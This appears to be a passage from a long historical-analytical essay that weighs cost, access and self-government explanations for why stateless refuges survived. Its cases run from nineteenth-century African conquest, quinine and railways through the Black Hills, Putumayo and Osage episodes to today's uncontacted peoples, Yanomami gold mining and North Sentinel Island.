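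The cost account could therefore be wrong about where states arose but right about where they stopped expanding. The Tswana founded states in very thinly populated country, but a Tswana chief could still have judged that an even emptier district was not worth governing. The dense stateless societies are harder to reconcile with the theory. If a strong state lay close to one of them, its ruler had many potential taxpayers nearby, and if he did not try to govern them, some other cost must have deterred him. He may have had no practical way to reach them, or their political order may have made taxes too hard to collect.

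To test the cost account on refuges, researchers would need to list the districts around existing states and record each district's population before the state arrived, its distance from the state and how difficult its terrain was. They would then note whether the state governed the district, tried and failed, or never tried. If the cost account is right, most sparse districts should fall into the last group, even those that were easy to reach. Comparing only governed and ungoverned districts would not test this, because it would group the districts Spain failed to govern in Luzon with those Rome chose not to govern.

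The two studies discussed here use a scale that Murdock created for ethnic groups, as does about half of the research on precolonial centralization, by Wilfahrt's estimate. She objects that the borders of African states rarely matched those of ethnic groups, so the scale can miss whole kingdoms. It misses Sanwi, for example, on the present border between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, where a king's officials taxed the coastal trade from around 1700. Such errors make any real link between density and states harder to detect. Wilfahrt has therefore compiled part of the necessary data in an atlas of 248 nineteenth-century African states, with their capitals and other centres of power.

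The atlas does not cover areas that paid tribute only occasionally or were loosely attached to a state, where many refuges would be. Wilfahrt also had to estimate how far each state reached, and she assumed that its power extended about eight hours' walk from its main centres, with allowances for slopes and rivers. That is a reasonable way to draw a map, but using its borders to test the access account would be circular, because she drew them partly on the assumption that difficult terrain kept states out.

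## What happened when quinine, steamboats and railways made interiors cheaper to reach

One way to avoid this circularity is to follow the same places over time. During the nineteenth century the African interior became much safer and cheaper for Europeans to reach, while its terrain stayed the same. If the access account is right, European states should have moved in soon afterwards. If the cost account is right, they should have waited until they had a reason to go, and might then have paid to make the journey easier.

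The historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) makes the best-known argument for the importance of technology. He argued that steamboats, medicine and modern weapons gave Western countries new power over nature and other peoples. He thought disease had been the main obstacle in West Africa, and that Europeans needed "a triumph over disease" before they could break into the interior. In his view, quinine taken regularly to prevent malaria gave them that triumph.

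In Headrick's model, as Gillin (2018) describes it in *Science on the Niger*, imperial expansion needs both an economic motive and the technical means, and follows once both are in place. A state with only one of the two does not expand under this model, so the test is whether the motive or the means came last.

### Two voyages up the Niger

By 1840 Britain had a motive to enter the Niger region. The anti-slavery campaigner Thomas Fowell Buxton had given the government a petition against West African slavery with more than 1.5 million signatures, and the colonial secretary, Lord John Russell, agreed to send three iron steamships up the river to open trade, spread Christianity and persuade local chiefs to give up the slave trade. Gillin reports that Russell also feared the French, the Portuguese or the Texans would seize the Niger if Britain did not settle there, so he told the officers to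 buy land if they got the chance.

By 1842, the Treasury had spent £82,054 on the ships for the Niger expedition. The expedition's promoters believed that bad air caused fever, so they hoped to purify the crew's air with an elaborate ventilation system by the Edinburgh chemist David Boswell Reid. The ships entered the river in 1841, and the *Medical History* of the voyage lists what happened to the Europeans on board (*Medical History of the 1841 Niger expedition*).

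| Ship | Days in the river | Europeans | Fever cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | 64 | 62 | 55 | 23 |
| Wilberforce | 45 | 56 | 48 | 7 |
| Soudan | 40 | 27 | 27 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **145** | **130** | **40** |

The 158 Black members of the expedition fared far better, with only 11 catching fever and none dying of it. All 11 were among the 25 men who had joined the ships in England. The other 133 had joined on the African coast and had presumably acquired resistance to malaria in childhood, which men of African descent from England might lack.

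The 1841 voyage is good evidence that refuges survived because states could not reach them. The government wanted to enter and paid for specially built ships, but had to give up because of fever. A larger budget would not have helped, since Reid's machinery could not stop a disease carried by mosquitoes.

Thomas Thomson, an assistant surgeon, was one of the fifteen Europeans who escaped fever on the river. He had used cinchona bark during the expedition, and he published his observations on quinine in *The Lancet* in 1846. Baikie's *Narrative of an exploring voyage up the rivers Kwora and Binue* describes another expedition, which went up the Niger and its tributary the Benue in 1854. This time the Europeans took quinine as a preventive, and all twelve survived.

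Quinine works against malaria and very probably helped the second expedition, but the survival of all twelve men does not prove it, because the sample is small. At the average death rate of 1841, 28 per cent, all twelve would have survived only about one time in fifty. But death rates that year differed greatly between ships, and at the Wilberforce's rate of one in eight, all twelve would have survived about one time in five without any drug. The second expedition also exposed less than a tenth as many Europeans to the river, which would have reduced the number of deaths whatever medicine they took.

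### The thirty years after 1854

The main European partition of Africa began around 1884, thirty years after the successful voyage. If fever alone had kept European states out, they should have moved in sooner.

A defender of the access account can reply that fever was only one of several barriers. Rapids stopped steamboats on most rivers, so travellers still needed porters. European armies also lacked a decisive advantage in weapons until late in the century. In *Disease and Empire*, quoted by Bioeconometrician, the historian Philip Curtin singles out new weapons among the technologies of the 1880s and 1890s because they "brought cheap victory" over people who could not get them. If this advantage in weapons came last, European armies gained the means of conquest only shortly before the partition.

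According to the cost account, the thirty-year delay occurred because few governments wanted the interior enough to pay for it. After the disaster of 1841, opponents of intervention in Britain argued that the state should leave such territory to private traders. European powers did not compete seriously for land until the 1880s, when each had to consider what it would lose if a rival claimed it first.

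The self-government account has little to offer here, because African institutions did not suddenly change in the 1880s.

Events at Kumasi, the capital of the Asante kingdom in what is now Ghana, help to separate a state's motive for reaching a place from its means of doing so. In 1874 a British army marched there from the coast to punish the Asante, under orders that every man take quinine and that all drinking water be boiled and filtered. The soldiers followed these orders imperfectly, but they reached the city, destroyed it and went home. In 1873 the British had considered a railway to carry troops to Kumasi, but they dropped the plan when the war ended (Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi, 2017, *How colonial railroads defined Africa's economic geography*).

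Britain did not annex the Asante kingdom until 1896. Porters still carried everything inland, as they had in 1874, and the army knew about quinine both times. Weapons had improved, which is consistent with Headrick's argument, but the British had already beaten the Asante with the older weapons and shown no wish to stay. The biggest change by 1896 was that France and Germany held territory on either side.

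Britain may have been able to raid Kumasi in 1874 but not govern it, since a garrison would have needed constant supplies by porter. That would support the view that poor access protected the kingdom. However, the British government did not try to find out whether it could supply a garrison, and when it later took the kingdom, it still had to rely on porters for another seven years.

### How France expanded while its soldiers kept dying

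French experience is even harder for Headrick to explain. In *Malaria and French Imperialism*, William Cohen (1983) found that French forces used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century and that many of their men kept dying of malaria. During the conquest of the French Sudan, now largely Mali, the death rate among the French was 280 per 1,000, but the empire still grew steadily.

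Some of the neglect came from confusion about the disease. In 1902 the school that trained France's colonial administrators still taught that malaria came from unhealthy vapours, and one experienced doctor had dismissed the parasites that cause it as "pseudo microbes". Large doses of quinine also caused nausea, vomiting and ringing in the ears, so soldiers had an immediate reason to avoid it.

To reduce European deaths, the French recruited African soldiers in territories they had already conquered and sent them to conquer the next ones. The death rate among Europeans fell as fewer of them fought. Once the fighting was over, better housing and communications made life healthier for the Europeans who remained. Cohen concludes that the expansion of the empire lowered the death rate, contrary to the usual view that a lower death rate made expansion possible.

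The death rates per 1,000 that he gives for French troops, and those Bioeconometrician takes from Curtin for Madagascar, fit this reading.

| Territory | During or near the conquest | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 77 (1837–47) | 11 (1892) |
| Tunisia | 61 (1881) | 12 (1892) |
| Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) | 115 (1861) | 29 (1892) |
| Madagascar | 300 (1895) | 30 (1897), 5 (1913) |

The Algerian figures are decades apart, so better medicine may account for much of the fall. Madagascar is a better comparison because its figures are only two years apart. During the French invasion of 1895, disease killed soldiers at a rate of 300 per 1,000. By 1897 the rate among troops in barracks was a tenth of that. Medicine had not improved enough in that time to explain the drop, but the soldiers had stopped marching through the countryside and moved into permanent quarters.

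Curtin drew a similar distinction between barracks and campaigns across Africa. Deaths in barracks fell fairly steadily as armies provided cleaner water and better quarters, while deaths on campaign rose and fell without much of a pattern, as Bioeconometrician recounts. The British force that failed to relieve Khartoum in 1885 lost men to disease at twice the rate of the army that had marched on Kumasi eleven years earlier, yet a British campaign in Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe, had the lowest rate of any major overseas deployment up to 1896. Commanders did not always act on what was known about preventing fever, and Curtin singles out the Madagascar campaign as the height of irresponsibility.

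He also explains why commanders could be careless. Armies chose officers for dash and bravery, and the public seldom heard about soldiers who died of disease. When it did, critics blamed the medical department for treating the sick badly and rarely asked why so many had fallen ill. So deaths from disease mattered little to the people who decided whether to invade. The governor in Manila had been more careful in 1796, when he calculated the cost of widows' pensions.

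Using local recruits could greatly reduce European deaths. In an invented example, a government needs 3,000 soldiers for a year in country where 280 of every 1,000 Europeans die. If all 3,000 are European, 840 die. If it instead sends 300 European officers and recruits 2,700 local men, who die at a rate of 20 per 1,000, it loses 84 Europeans and 54 Africans. European deaths fall by nine-tenths, even though the fever is just as dangerous to each European.

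Europeans could have got round the barrier of fever before they had quinine by raising an army of Africans. Fever therefore explains their long absence less well than the deaths of 1841 suggest.

The recruits had to come from places with similar diseases. Britain and France sometimes sent Caribbean soldiers of African descent to West Africa in the belief that their ancestry would protect them, and many died, much as Black sailors from England had fallen ill on the Niger. A European power therefore needed the cooperation of people who lived in the region, which was easier to get where neighbouring peoples were already rivals, so how well fever protected a society depended partly on its relations with its neighbours.

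### What a railway did to the price of control

Railways lowered the cost of moving supplies far more than steamboats could, because trains could reach places without rivers. In *Reinventing the Wheel*, Chaves, Engerman and Robinson (2013) collected data on the cost of moving goods in British West Africa, where porters had carried most loads on their heads.

One estimate is based on a porter who carried 60 pounds, walked 15 miles a day and earned 9 pence a day. A British ton is 2,240 pounds, so moving one ton took about 37 porters, who together earned about 336 pence a day. Dividing by 15 miles gives about 22 pence, or 1 shilling and 10 pence, to move one ton one mile. Most colonial officials gave higher figures, between 2 and 5 shillings, perhaps because some allowed for sickness and supervision, though officials also had an interest in making African transport look backward.

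The table compares the cost of porters and trains in three places, in shillings per ton-mile (a shilling was 12 pence). The Nigerian figures come from Chaves and colleagues, the Gold Coast figures from Jedwab and Moradi's *Colonial Investments and Long-Term Development in Africa*, and the East African figures from Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi's *History, Path Dependence and Development* (2014).

| Place | Porters | Railway | Porters' cost as a multiple of rail |
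|---|---|---|---|
| Zaria, northern Nigeria, 1920s | 2.5 | under 0.17 | about 15 |
| Gold Coast, about 1910 | 5 | 0.4–0.6 | 8–12 |
| Mombasa to Lake Victoria, 1902 | 11 | 0.09 | about 120 |

The East African ratio is probably exceptional. Porters on an older, much longer caravan route from the lake to Zanzibar cost about 3.5 shillings per ton-mile, which was still nearly forty times the train's rate.

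Differences of this size determined which goods were worth moving. In the early 1910s, a ton of coffee sold for about 1,300 shillings in the port of Mombasa. Porters would have charged about 3,400 shillings, more than two and a half times that price, to carry it the 311 miles by road between Mombasa and Nairobi. The same journey cost about 29 shillings by train.

As with ox carts, the food that the carriers ate also limited how far they could take supplies. If a porter ate two pounds a day, he would finish a 60-pound load in 30 days, after about 450 miles. The lake kingdoms of Uganda lay 600 miles from the coast, so no caravan could have supplied a garrison there with food from the coast alone. Caravans did make the journey, presumably by buying or seizing food on the way, which made them depend on the people whose land they crossed.

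None of these prices includes the cost of building the line. To allow for it, Chaves and colleagues estimated what porters would have charged to move everything the trains carried, subtracted what customers paid the railway, and compared the saving with the money invested. In Nigeria, one year's saving was about as large as all the money spent on the railways up to then. In the Gold Coast and Sierra Leone, it was close to half of what had been spent for much of the period. These estimates overstate the actual gain, because people would have shipped far less at porters' prices. Construction was cheap partly because colonial governments forced Africans to work on the lines.

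Europeans had not built railways in the African interior decades earlier partly because a government needs control of the land before it can lay track across it. Britain began its first lines in Sierra Leone and Lagos in 1896 and in the Gold Coast in 1898, after the European powers had already divided most of the continent. Railways cannot have opened these interiors to conquest, but they made it much cheaper to move troops, officials and goods through them afterwards.

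The recorded reasons for building the lines support the same conclusion. Jedwab and Moradi looked up the motive for each railway in Africa and found that military domination figured in 35.5 per cent of cases, mining in 36 per cent and cash crops in 42.4 per cent. The shares total more than 100 per cent because some lines had several purposes. In later slides, *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Africa* (2015), they say that the colonisers built "mostly for military domination", which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless it refers to the earliest lines. The military category covers both defence against rival powers and sending troops quickly against local people. About a third of lines were therefore meant, at least in part, to lower the cost of control directly.

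Many railways had mixed purposes. In the Gold Coast, mining companies lobbied for a line to the gold fields and got it, although surveys had found better prospects for farm exports elsewhere. The government then extended the line to Kumasi so that it could send troops there quickly. Trains reached the city in 1903, seven years after the annexation.

African rulers understood that a railway could help or harm them. In 1895 an Asante mission went to London to hire British engineers to build a railway, but Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, blocked the plan. Chaves and colleagues think this was probably because Britain did not want African states to modernise on their own terms. Ethiopia was the only independent African state to build a railway, from Djibouti to Addis Ababa, and its leaders worried that the line would invite conquest. High transport costs handicapped states that wanted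 to remain outside European rule, but also helped protect them from it.

### The Uganda Railway

Britain's railway from Mombasa to Lake Victoria is the clearest example of a state claiming a place first and paying for access later. A chartered company first ran the territory for Britain. According to the radical MP Henry Labouchere, the company gave up Uganda "as a bad speculation" and the government took it over (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates).

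In 1896 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, explained why the government should build a railway to Uganda, which a company had found unprofitable. A revolt had just broken out in Matabeleland, in what is now Zimbabwe, and Salisbury said it showed the danger of letting British authority run "very far in advance of your power of moving up" supplies and troops (Hansard). Uganda was 600 miles from the sea, the first hundred miles of the route had almost no water, and men had to carry every load on their heads. Salisbury also expected the railway to put ordinary caravans out of business, so that any caravan still walking to the coast would be recognisable as a slave caravan.

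Parliament authorised up to £3 million that year (Hansard's *Uganda Railway Consolidated Fund*). In 1900 Salisbury had to ask for nearly £5 million. He admitted that the government had begun without a proper survey to save time, because one of the line's main purposes was "to give us military access to the country" when Britain might have clashed with another European power (Hansard (1900)). The first train reached the lake in December 1901, and the line cost more than £5,317,000 in the end (*British and German East Africa, and Uganda*), 77 per cent over the original limit. Hamshere's *The Uganda Railway* also attributes the line to a mixture of philanthropic and strategic reasons and says it was not a commercial enterprise.

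Under the decision rule, the British government was paying mainly to forestall rivals and secure a claim it had already made. The company had given up Uganda partly because transport costs were high, but the government kept it and spent several million pounds to lower those costs.

The British at first regarded Kenya as little more than the way to Uganda, but its peoples bore much of the consequence of the railway built across it. As Jedwab and colleagues describe, engineers chose the cheapest route, which ran through thinly settled areas with no freight for the trains to carry. To make the railway pay, the colonial government took land along it and offered it to European settlers. The line made this land worth taking, although it had not been built to reach it. An area protected by having few people and little to tax could therefore lose that protection simply because it lay on the way to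 somewhere a state wanted to go.

### Whether the means or the motive came first

Quinine provides clearer evidence on this question than weapons do. French chemists isolated it long before any government planned to conquer the African interior, so it made the interior easier to reach for reasons that had little to do with conquest. Its effect on European expansion was slow and uneven. Britain used it to reach Kumasi and then withdrew, while France conquered a large territory without using it much. The new guns spread at about the same time as the competition for territory, so either could have prompted European governments to act.

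Railways are different because governments mostly had to decide to pay for them. By Jedwab and Moradi's figures, railways took 31.4 per cent of public spending in the Gold Coast between 1898 and 1931, while the running costs of education took about 4 per cent. The railway share was 19.3 per cent in Kenya and 30 per cent in French West Africa, over somewhat different periods. A colonial government with so little money would hardly have spent this much on access unless it expected to use it.

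The Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, had access to the same technology much earlier. Construction of its first railway began in 1859, but in the early 1870s the colony still had only 57 miles of line. Then the rush to the Kimberley diamond fields gave the government a reason to build inland, and by 1910 the network was more than 3,300 miles long. Herranz-Loncán and Fourie (2016) found in *For the public benefit* that the colony's legislators did not regard the railways as a military tool, so the motive was very different from the one in Uganda. In both places, though, the state paid to make the interior cheaper to reach after it had found a reason to go there.

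On this evidence, cheaper access alone brought European states into few places, and states with a strong motive often paid to make access cheaper. That favours the cost account for the late nineteenth century, but it does not show that a determined state could always have got in by spending enough. By the 1890s engineers knew how to build a railway across 600 miles of difficult country, and the main uncertainty was the price. In 1841 the British government had also been willing to pay, but nobody yet knew what it needed to buy.

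## What happened when something valuable was found on marginal land

Even where governments built railways to mines, they often gained a motive to enter and a cheaper way to get there so close together that the effects are hard to separate. A cleaner test of the cost account is a case where something valuable turns up in a refuge while the terrain, weapons and transport stay nearly the same. The cost account predicts that the state will then enter within a few years, whereas the access account predicts only more failed attempts.

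### Gold in the Black Hills

The Black Hills, an isolated range in what is now South Dakota, come close to these conditions. In 1868 the United States ended a war with the Lakota Sioux that had gone badly for it. The army abandoned three forts, and in the Treaty of Fort Laramie the government promised the Sioux a reservation that included the hills. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) quotes the pledge of "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The Sioux could give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* explains that this was a safeguard against a deal with a minority of the tribe.

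In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led about 1,000 men into the Black Hills and reported gold. Prospectors followed illegally, and the army at first tried to expel them, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. In the summer of 1875 General George Crook ordered about 1,000 miners to leave. Many did, but then came back.

That September a government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year for the right to mine them. The Lakota refused, and some chiefs named a price of $70 million. In November President Grant decided to stop enforcing the ban on miners without formally lifting it. The ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876* describes this as a choice between the trespassers and the treaty. The army then ordered the Lakota and Northern Cheyenne bands living off the reservation to move onto it, and Macmillan's *The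 Fight for the Black Hills* notes that the army threatened to hunt down those who refused. By rough counts, about 10,000 miners and settlers had reached the hills by the spring of 1876.

The army sent about 2,500 men in three columns. Crazy Horse's warriors stopped Crook on 17 June, and eight days later the Lakota and their allies killed Custer and more than 250 of his regiment at the Little Bighorn. Congress responded in August by cutting off the food rations it owed the Sioux until they gave up the hills. Government commissioners then collected signatures from about a tenth of the adult men, not the required three-quarters, but Congress took the land anyway on 28 February 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation for it, which came to about $105 million with interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

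Congress passed the act that took the Black Hills only two and a half years after Custer's report. No railway reached the hills until the mid-1880s, so soldiers in 1876 travelled much as they had in 1868. The cost account predicts this kind of quick seizure, even when travel has become little easier.

The gold made little difference to the federal budget, however, because the miners kept most of it. In 1868 leaving the Lakota alone cost the government nothing, but by 1875 honouring the treaty meant paying soldiers every year to keep thousands of armed citizens out of the hills. The decision rule used so far treats staying out as free, which is wrong once a state's own people want to go in. War also cost less than the government had offered for the hills. The War Department later put the cost of the campaign at about $2.3 million.

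The case is an imperfect test. The government already had some interest in the hills before Custer found gold, because rumours of gold had circulated for years and the army wanted a site for a fort. A financial panic in 1873 had also left many men out of work and willing to risk prospecting. A more serious problem is that the Lakota were becoming easier to control. Hunters were destroying the bison herds, and many Lakota had come to depend on government rations, so Congress could win by threatening to cut off food after the army had lost its biggest battle.

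### Rubber on the Putumayo

Miners in the Black Hills wanted the land, and the Lakota were in their way. On the Putumayo river, in Amazon forest that Peru and Colombia both claimed, a company wanted the inhabitants for their labor.

Demand for bicycle and car tyres pushed up the price of rubber from the 1890s. The wild trees grew scattered through the forest, so collecting rubber took many people who knew the area. Around 1900 the Peruvian trader Julio César Arana began to take over the Putumayo trade from Colombian rivals, and in 1907 he registered the Peruvian Amazon Company in London. Its agents forced Huitoto, Bora, Andoque and Ocaina people to gather rubber, and flogged or killed those who brought too little.

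The British government sent a consul, Roger Casement, to investigate in 1910 because the company was British and had recruited about 200 Barbadians, who were British subjects. Casement found that the men who ran the collecting stations earned commission on the rubber, which gave each of them reason to extract as much as he could before he went home. Estimates from the time put the output at 4,000 tons in twelve years and the deaths at 30,000 or more, about seven or eight for every ton. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the estimate of deaths could be far from the true number, but later historians have not doubted that the killing was enormous.

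Running away worked much less well here than in Luzon. Igorots who retreated to poorer ground left the gold mines and good fields behind, so there was less reason to follow them. When a Huitoto family fled, the company lost the revenue it made from them, so each person was worth catching even though remote ground still slowed the hunt. Armed parties hunted fugitives through the forest for days, and some crossed the Caquetá river to the north to bring them back.

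Sparse population did not protect these peoples either. Jeffrey Herbst's argument applies to rulers who have to pay for officials, courts and roads, but the company provided almost none of these. A few hundred armed men were enough to seize labour across a wide area. Arana's stations also strengthened Peru's claim against Colombia without Peru paying for an administration.

The fall in rubber's value also fits the cost account. In the years after 1910, rubber from Asian plantations undercut the wild product, and the company's hold on the Putumayo weakened even though the forest was no harder to cross. But Britain published Casement's report in 1912, and the company was collapsing by then, so the fall in price cannot fully explain the company's decline.

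### Oil under the Osage reservation

The Osage bought their reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, from the Cherokee in the early 1870s, after settlers had pushed them out of Kansas. Much of it was rocky and hard to plough. One Osage leader is said to have recommended it because white people would not want such land.

Drillers struck oil on the Osage reservation in 1897. A federal agent already supervised the reservation, so by then it was not strictly a refuge, but it shows what can follow a find when the state respects the inhabitants' title. In 1906 Congress divided the surface among the 2,229 people on the tribal roll. The Osage had negotiated for the tribe to keep the oil, gas and other minerals in common, and each person on the roll received an equal share of the income, called a headright. In 1923 the tribe took in about $30 million, or roughly $13,500 per headright, when many American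 workers earned less than $1,500 a year.

Outsiders sought the oil wealth through the Osages who held headrights, or shares of the oil income, rather than by military force. They could not freely buy headrights but could inherit them, and some married Osage women. Courts appointed white guardians to manage the money of Osages whom officials judged incompetent, often only because of their ancestry, and one government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. At least two dozen Osages were murdered or died in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s. William Hale, a local cattleman, arranged the killing of several members of one family so that their headrights would pass to his nephew's Osage wife. In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry.

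Legal title gave the Osage a great deal of protection. They kept their mineral estate, while the Lakota lost the Black Hills. The U.S. government had made written promises to both, but oil companies could extract Osage oil by paying royalties, so the government did not have to choose between its citizens' interests and its promise to the Osage. The danger moved from the tribe's land to the individuals with a claim on it. They had to rely on local courts and sheriffs for protection and often did not get it.

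### Peoples living out of contact today

In the twenty-first century, most peoples who live fully outside state rule avoid all contact with outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, with 95 per cent of them in the Amazon and 124 in Brazil. Oliveira's *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (2026) reports that Funai, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous peoples, had 115 records of isolated peoples in December 2026. In May, Funai had confirmed only 29 of its 114 records, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos* (2026).

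The governments concerned have aircraft and satellites, so the difficulty of reaching remote land no longer explains much about why refuges survive, though finding the people there is still hard. Funai confirmed the existence of one group, the Kawahiva, in 1999, but its field team did not film them until 2011. During the filming, a child saw the team and shouted the group's word for "enemy".

Survival lists what now threatens these peoples. The last column of the table applies its percentages to the 196 groups.

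| Threat | Share of groups | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any extraction of resources for profit | 96% | 188 |
| Logging | nearly 65% | 127 |
| Mining | over 40% | 78 or more |
| Drug traffickers | over 30% | 59 or more |
| Agribusiness | over 20% | 39 or more |
| Government infrastructure | 19% | 38 or more |
| Missionaries | over 1 in 6 | 33 or more |

Almost none of these threats comes from a state seeking to collect taxes. Survival also warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. It is a campaigning organisation with a reason to count threats broadly, and the list does not show how often a threat ends in contact. Still, only a very large exaggeration would change the pattern, in which outsiders come mainly for timber, minerals and land. According to the report, disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of the people in a newly contacted group in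 the Brazilian Amazon.

Protection can be cheap by comparison. In May 2026 surveyors began marking the boundary of the Kawahiva's 411,000-hectare territory, on a budget of 5.5 million reais, or about 13 reais per hectare. They worked under police guard because loggers and land-grabbers wanted the area. Brasil 247 also reports that the territory had gone four years without recorded deforestation. The marking began 27 years after the state confirmed that the Kawahiva existed.

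People in a refuge sometimes come out to look for food. Jornal de Brasília's *Indígenas isolados entram em contato com moradores no Maranhão e geram preocupação* (2026) describes about twenty isolated people who did so in November, approaching a community on the Arariboia Indigenous land. Those who saw them were alarmed by how thin the children and old people were. Even if the state has left a forest alone, it may have become too small or too damaged to support the people living there.

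### The gold rush on Yanomami land

The Yanomami Indigenous land, on Brazil's border with Venezuela, is larger than Portugal. About 31,000 people live there in 384 villages, and outsiders reach most of it by air, according to *Terra Indígena Yanomami (TIY)*, a set of official slides. Brazil recognised the land in 1992, and the law forbids mining there.

Illegal mining for gold and tin ore grew sharply under President Jair Bolsonaro from 2019 to 2022. Repórter Brasil's *Garimpo inunda terra Yanomami com armas e causa mortes* (2026) reports that miners in the Xitei region won over young Yanomami with promises of goods and guns. Malaria and malnutrition spread, and in January 2023 the new government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva declared a public health emergency.

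The Brazilian government then worked to keep miners out, as the American army had done for a few months in 1875 before giving up. Federal teams destroyed airstrips, seized aircraft, blocked rivers and raided fuel depots outside the Yanomami territory. Between March 2024 and October 2026 they carried out 12,296 operations, or about 13 a day, and seized or disabled 66 aircraft and 109 airstrips, according to official figures in ISTOÉ's *Garimpo Yanomami perde dez aviões e 15 pistas clandestinas* (2026).

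Satellite data show a collapse in mining. Casa de Governo's *Operação de Desintrusão da Terra Indígena Yanomami* (2026), a presentation by the federal office that coordinates the campaign, gives these areas:

| | 1 March 2024 | 3 July 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active mining (hectares) | 4,570.56 | 4.44 | 99.9% |
| Area under miners' influence (hectares) | 2,688,840 | 19,907 | 99.3% |

The active mines always covered less than 0.05% of the territory, but they affected more than a quarter of it. The other set of official slides dates the higher figures to January 2023. The date matters for judging the campaign because, if the figures are from March 2024, mining was still at that level more than a year after the emergency began. Federal teams also found 67 camps to destroy between July and October 2026, and these are hard to fit into four hectares unless most were tiny, newly built or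 hidden under trees. ISTOÉ also reports that mining has not ended completely.

Some of the miners went elsewhere. Brasil de Fato reports that Greenpeace found the mined area on another Indigenous land, Sararé, grew by 93 per cent from 2023 to 2024, while mining among the Yanomami fell. *Estudo mostra avanço de garimpo ilegal de ouro na Terra Indígena Munduruku* (Wisentainer, 2026) reports that satellite images showed at least ten new illegal mining areas on Munduruku land, which the government cleared of invaders in 2024 and 2025. Guns remained among the Yanomami, and thirty Yanomami with gunshot wounds reached the main hospital in Roraima's state capital in the first eight months of 2026. That figure excludes anyone who was not flown to the city.

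The miners did not think the state's change of policy was permanent either. After the first round of the presidential election, on 4 October 2026, Yanomami organisations reported that miners were dividing up plots, flying over the territory and telephoning young people to say they would return. Repórter Brasil's *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno* (2026) quotes one of these organisations, which thought the miners expected Bolsonaro's son Flávio to win. Lula won on 25 October by 51.79 per cent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio would have won if one voter in fifty had switched to him. He might not have done what the miners expected, but they were willing to spend money on aircraft and fuel because they believed he would.

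The effort to keep miners out has also greatly increased the state's presence on Yanomami land. Soldiers and Funai agents now occupy bases there, and the number of health workers for the area rose from 1,404 in 2023 to 2,107 in 2026. The Yanomami asked for much of this help, but they now need thirteen federal operations a day to keep their land, so they are no longer outside the state in the way their grandparents were.

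### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman chain, covers about 60 square kilometres and lies some 50 kilometres from the regional capital, Port Blair. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there, armed with bows and arrows. India's navy could easily land on the island, but India forbids anyone to do so.

Outsiders have landed on North Sentinel Island before. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took an armed party ashore and carried off six islanders. The two adults soon died of illness, and Portman sent the four children back with presents. From 1967 Indian officials and anthropologists occasionally visited to leave coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended these trips in the 1990s, partly because contact had brought disease to other Andaman peoples. Since then it has enforced an exclusion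 zone around the island. When an American missionary went ashore in 2018, the islanders killed him, and the police decided not to use force to recover the body.

Neither terrain nor cost keeps India out of North Sentinel, so the island is a refuge because of Indian policy. A state may choose to stay out because it sees nothing worth having, or because it has decided that outsiders should stay out and will spend something to enforce that. The islanders could not tell which kind of state they were dealing with when nobody was trying to land.

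Indifferent and protective states can act differently when a refuge becomes more valuable. If controlling a refuge costs 100 and would return 40, an indifferent state stays away, but it enters once a find pushes the return above 100. Suppose a protective state would also lose the equivalent of 50 by breaking its own rule, through lost court cases, lost votes or foreign buyers who refuse the product. It enters only if the return passes 150, so a find that raises the return to 130 would bring in the indifferent state but not the protective one. However, the protective state also has to pay to keep others out, and this expense grows with the value of the find. If it stops paying, private invaders may get in even though the government never decides to enter.

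Protection survives a rise in the land's value better than remoteness does, but only while someone keeps enforcing it. The protection promised in the Treaty of Fort Laramie lasted about fifteen months after Custer reported gold. The Yanomami had the same legal rights in 2021, when miners were pouring into their land, as in 2026, when the government had driven most of the miners out.

India turns boats away from North Sentinel, but nobody has found anything there that a government or company badly wants, so the policy has not been tested in that way. It is being tested on Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory, close to the shipping route through the Strait of Malacca. The government plans a large port there, and Survival warns that the project could wipe out the Shompen, most of whom avoid contact. Indian officials say that they will protect the Shompen and that the project will not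 displace them. But the government is treating the two islands differently, and the most obvious difference between them is how much each is worth to it.

### Finds that did not bring entry

A valuable find did not always end a refuge. Spain wanted the gold mines of Luzon but could not hold them, which fits the explanation that refuges survived because states could not reach them.

On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, a company opened the huge Panguna copper mine in 1972. It became one of the state's most important sources of income. Landowners who objected to the damage and to their small share of the money sabotaged the mine, and it closed in 1989. The government sent soldiers and blockaded the island, but the mine was still shut more than thirty years later. The self-government account explains this better than either of the others, because the state had already entered and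 local people pushed it out of one of the most valuable places in the country.

Ecuador has been more hesitant about the oil under Yasuní National Park, where the Tagaeri and Taromenane live in isolation. Drilling in the disputed block began in 2016, and in 2023 about 59 per cent of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. The government closed the first well only a year later. In Indonesia, nickel miners are still digging up the forest of the Hongana Manyawa, about 500 of whom live without contact, although Survival reports that one major partner has withdrawn from the project.

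Famous cases are a poor guide to how often states or companies entered a refuge after something valuable was found there. In a hypothetical set of 100 refuges with such finds, states or companies might enter 30. Historians might write well-known books about ten of those 30, because wars and massacres leave court cases and survivors' testimony, but about only one of the other 70, where a prospector filed a report and nobody came. A reader who knew all eleven books would think that a find leads to entry 91 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

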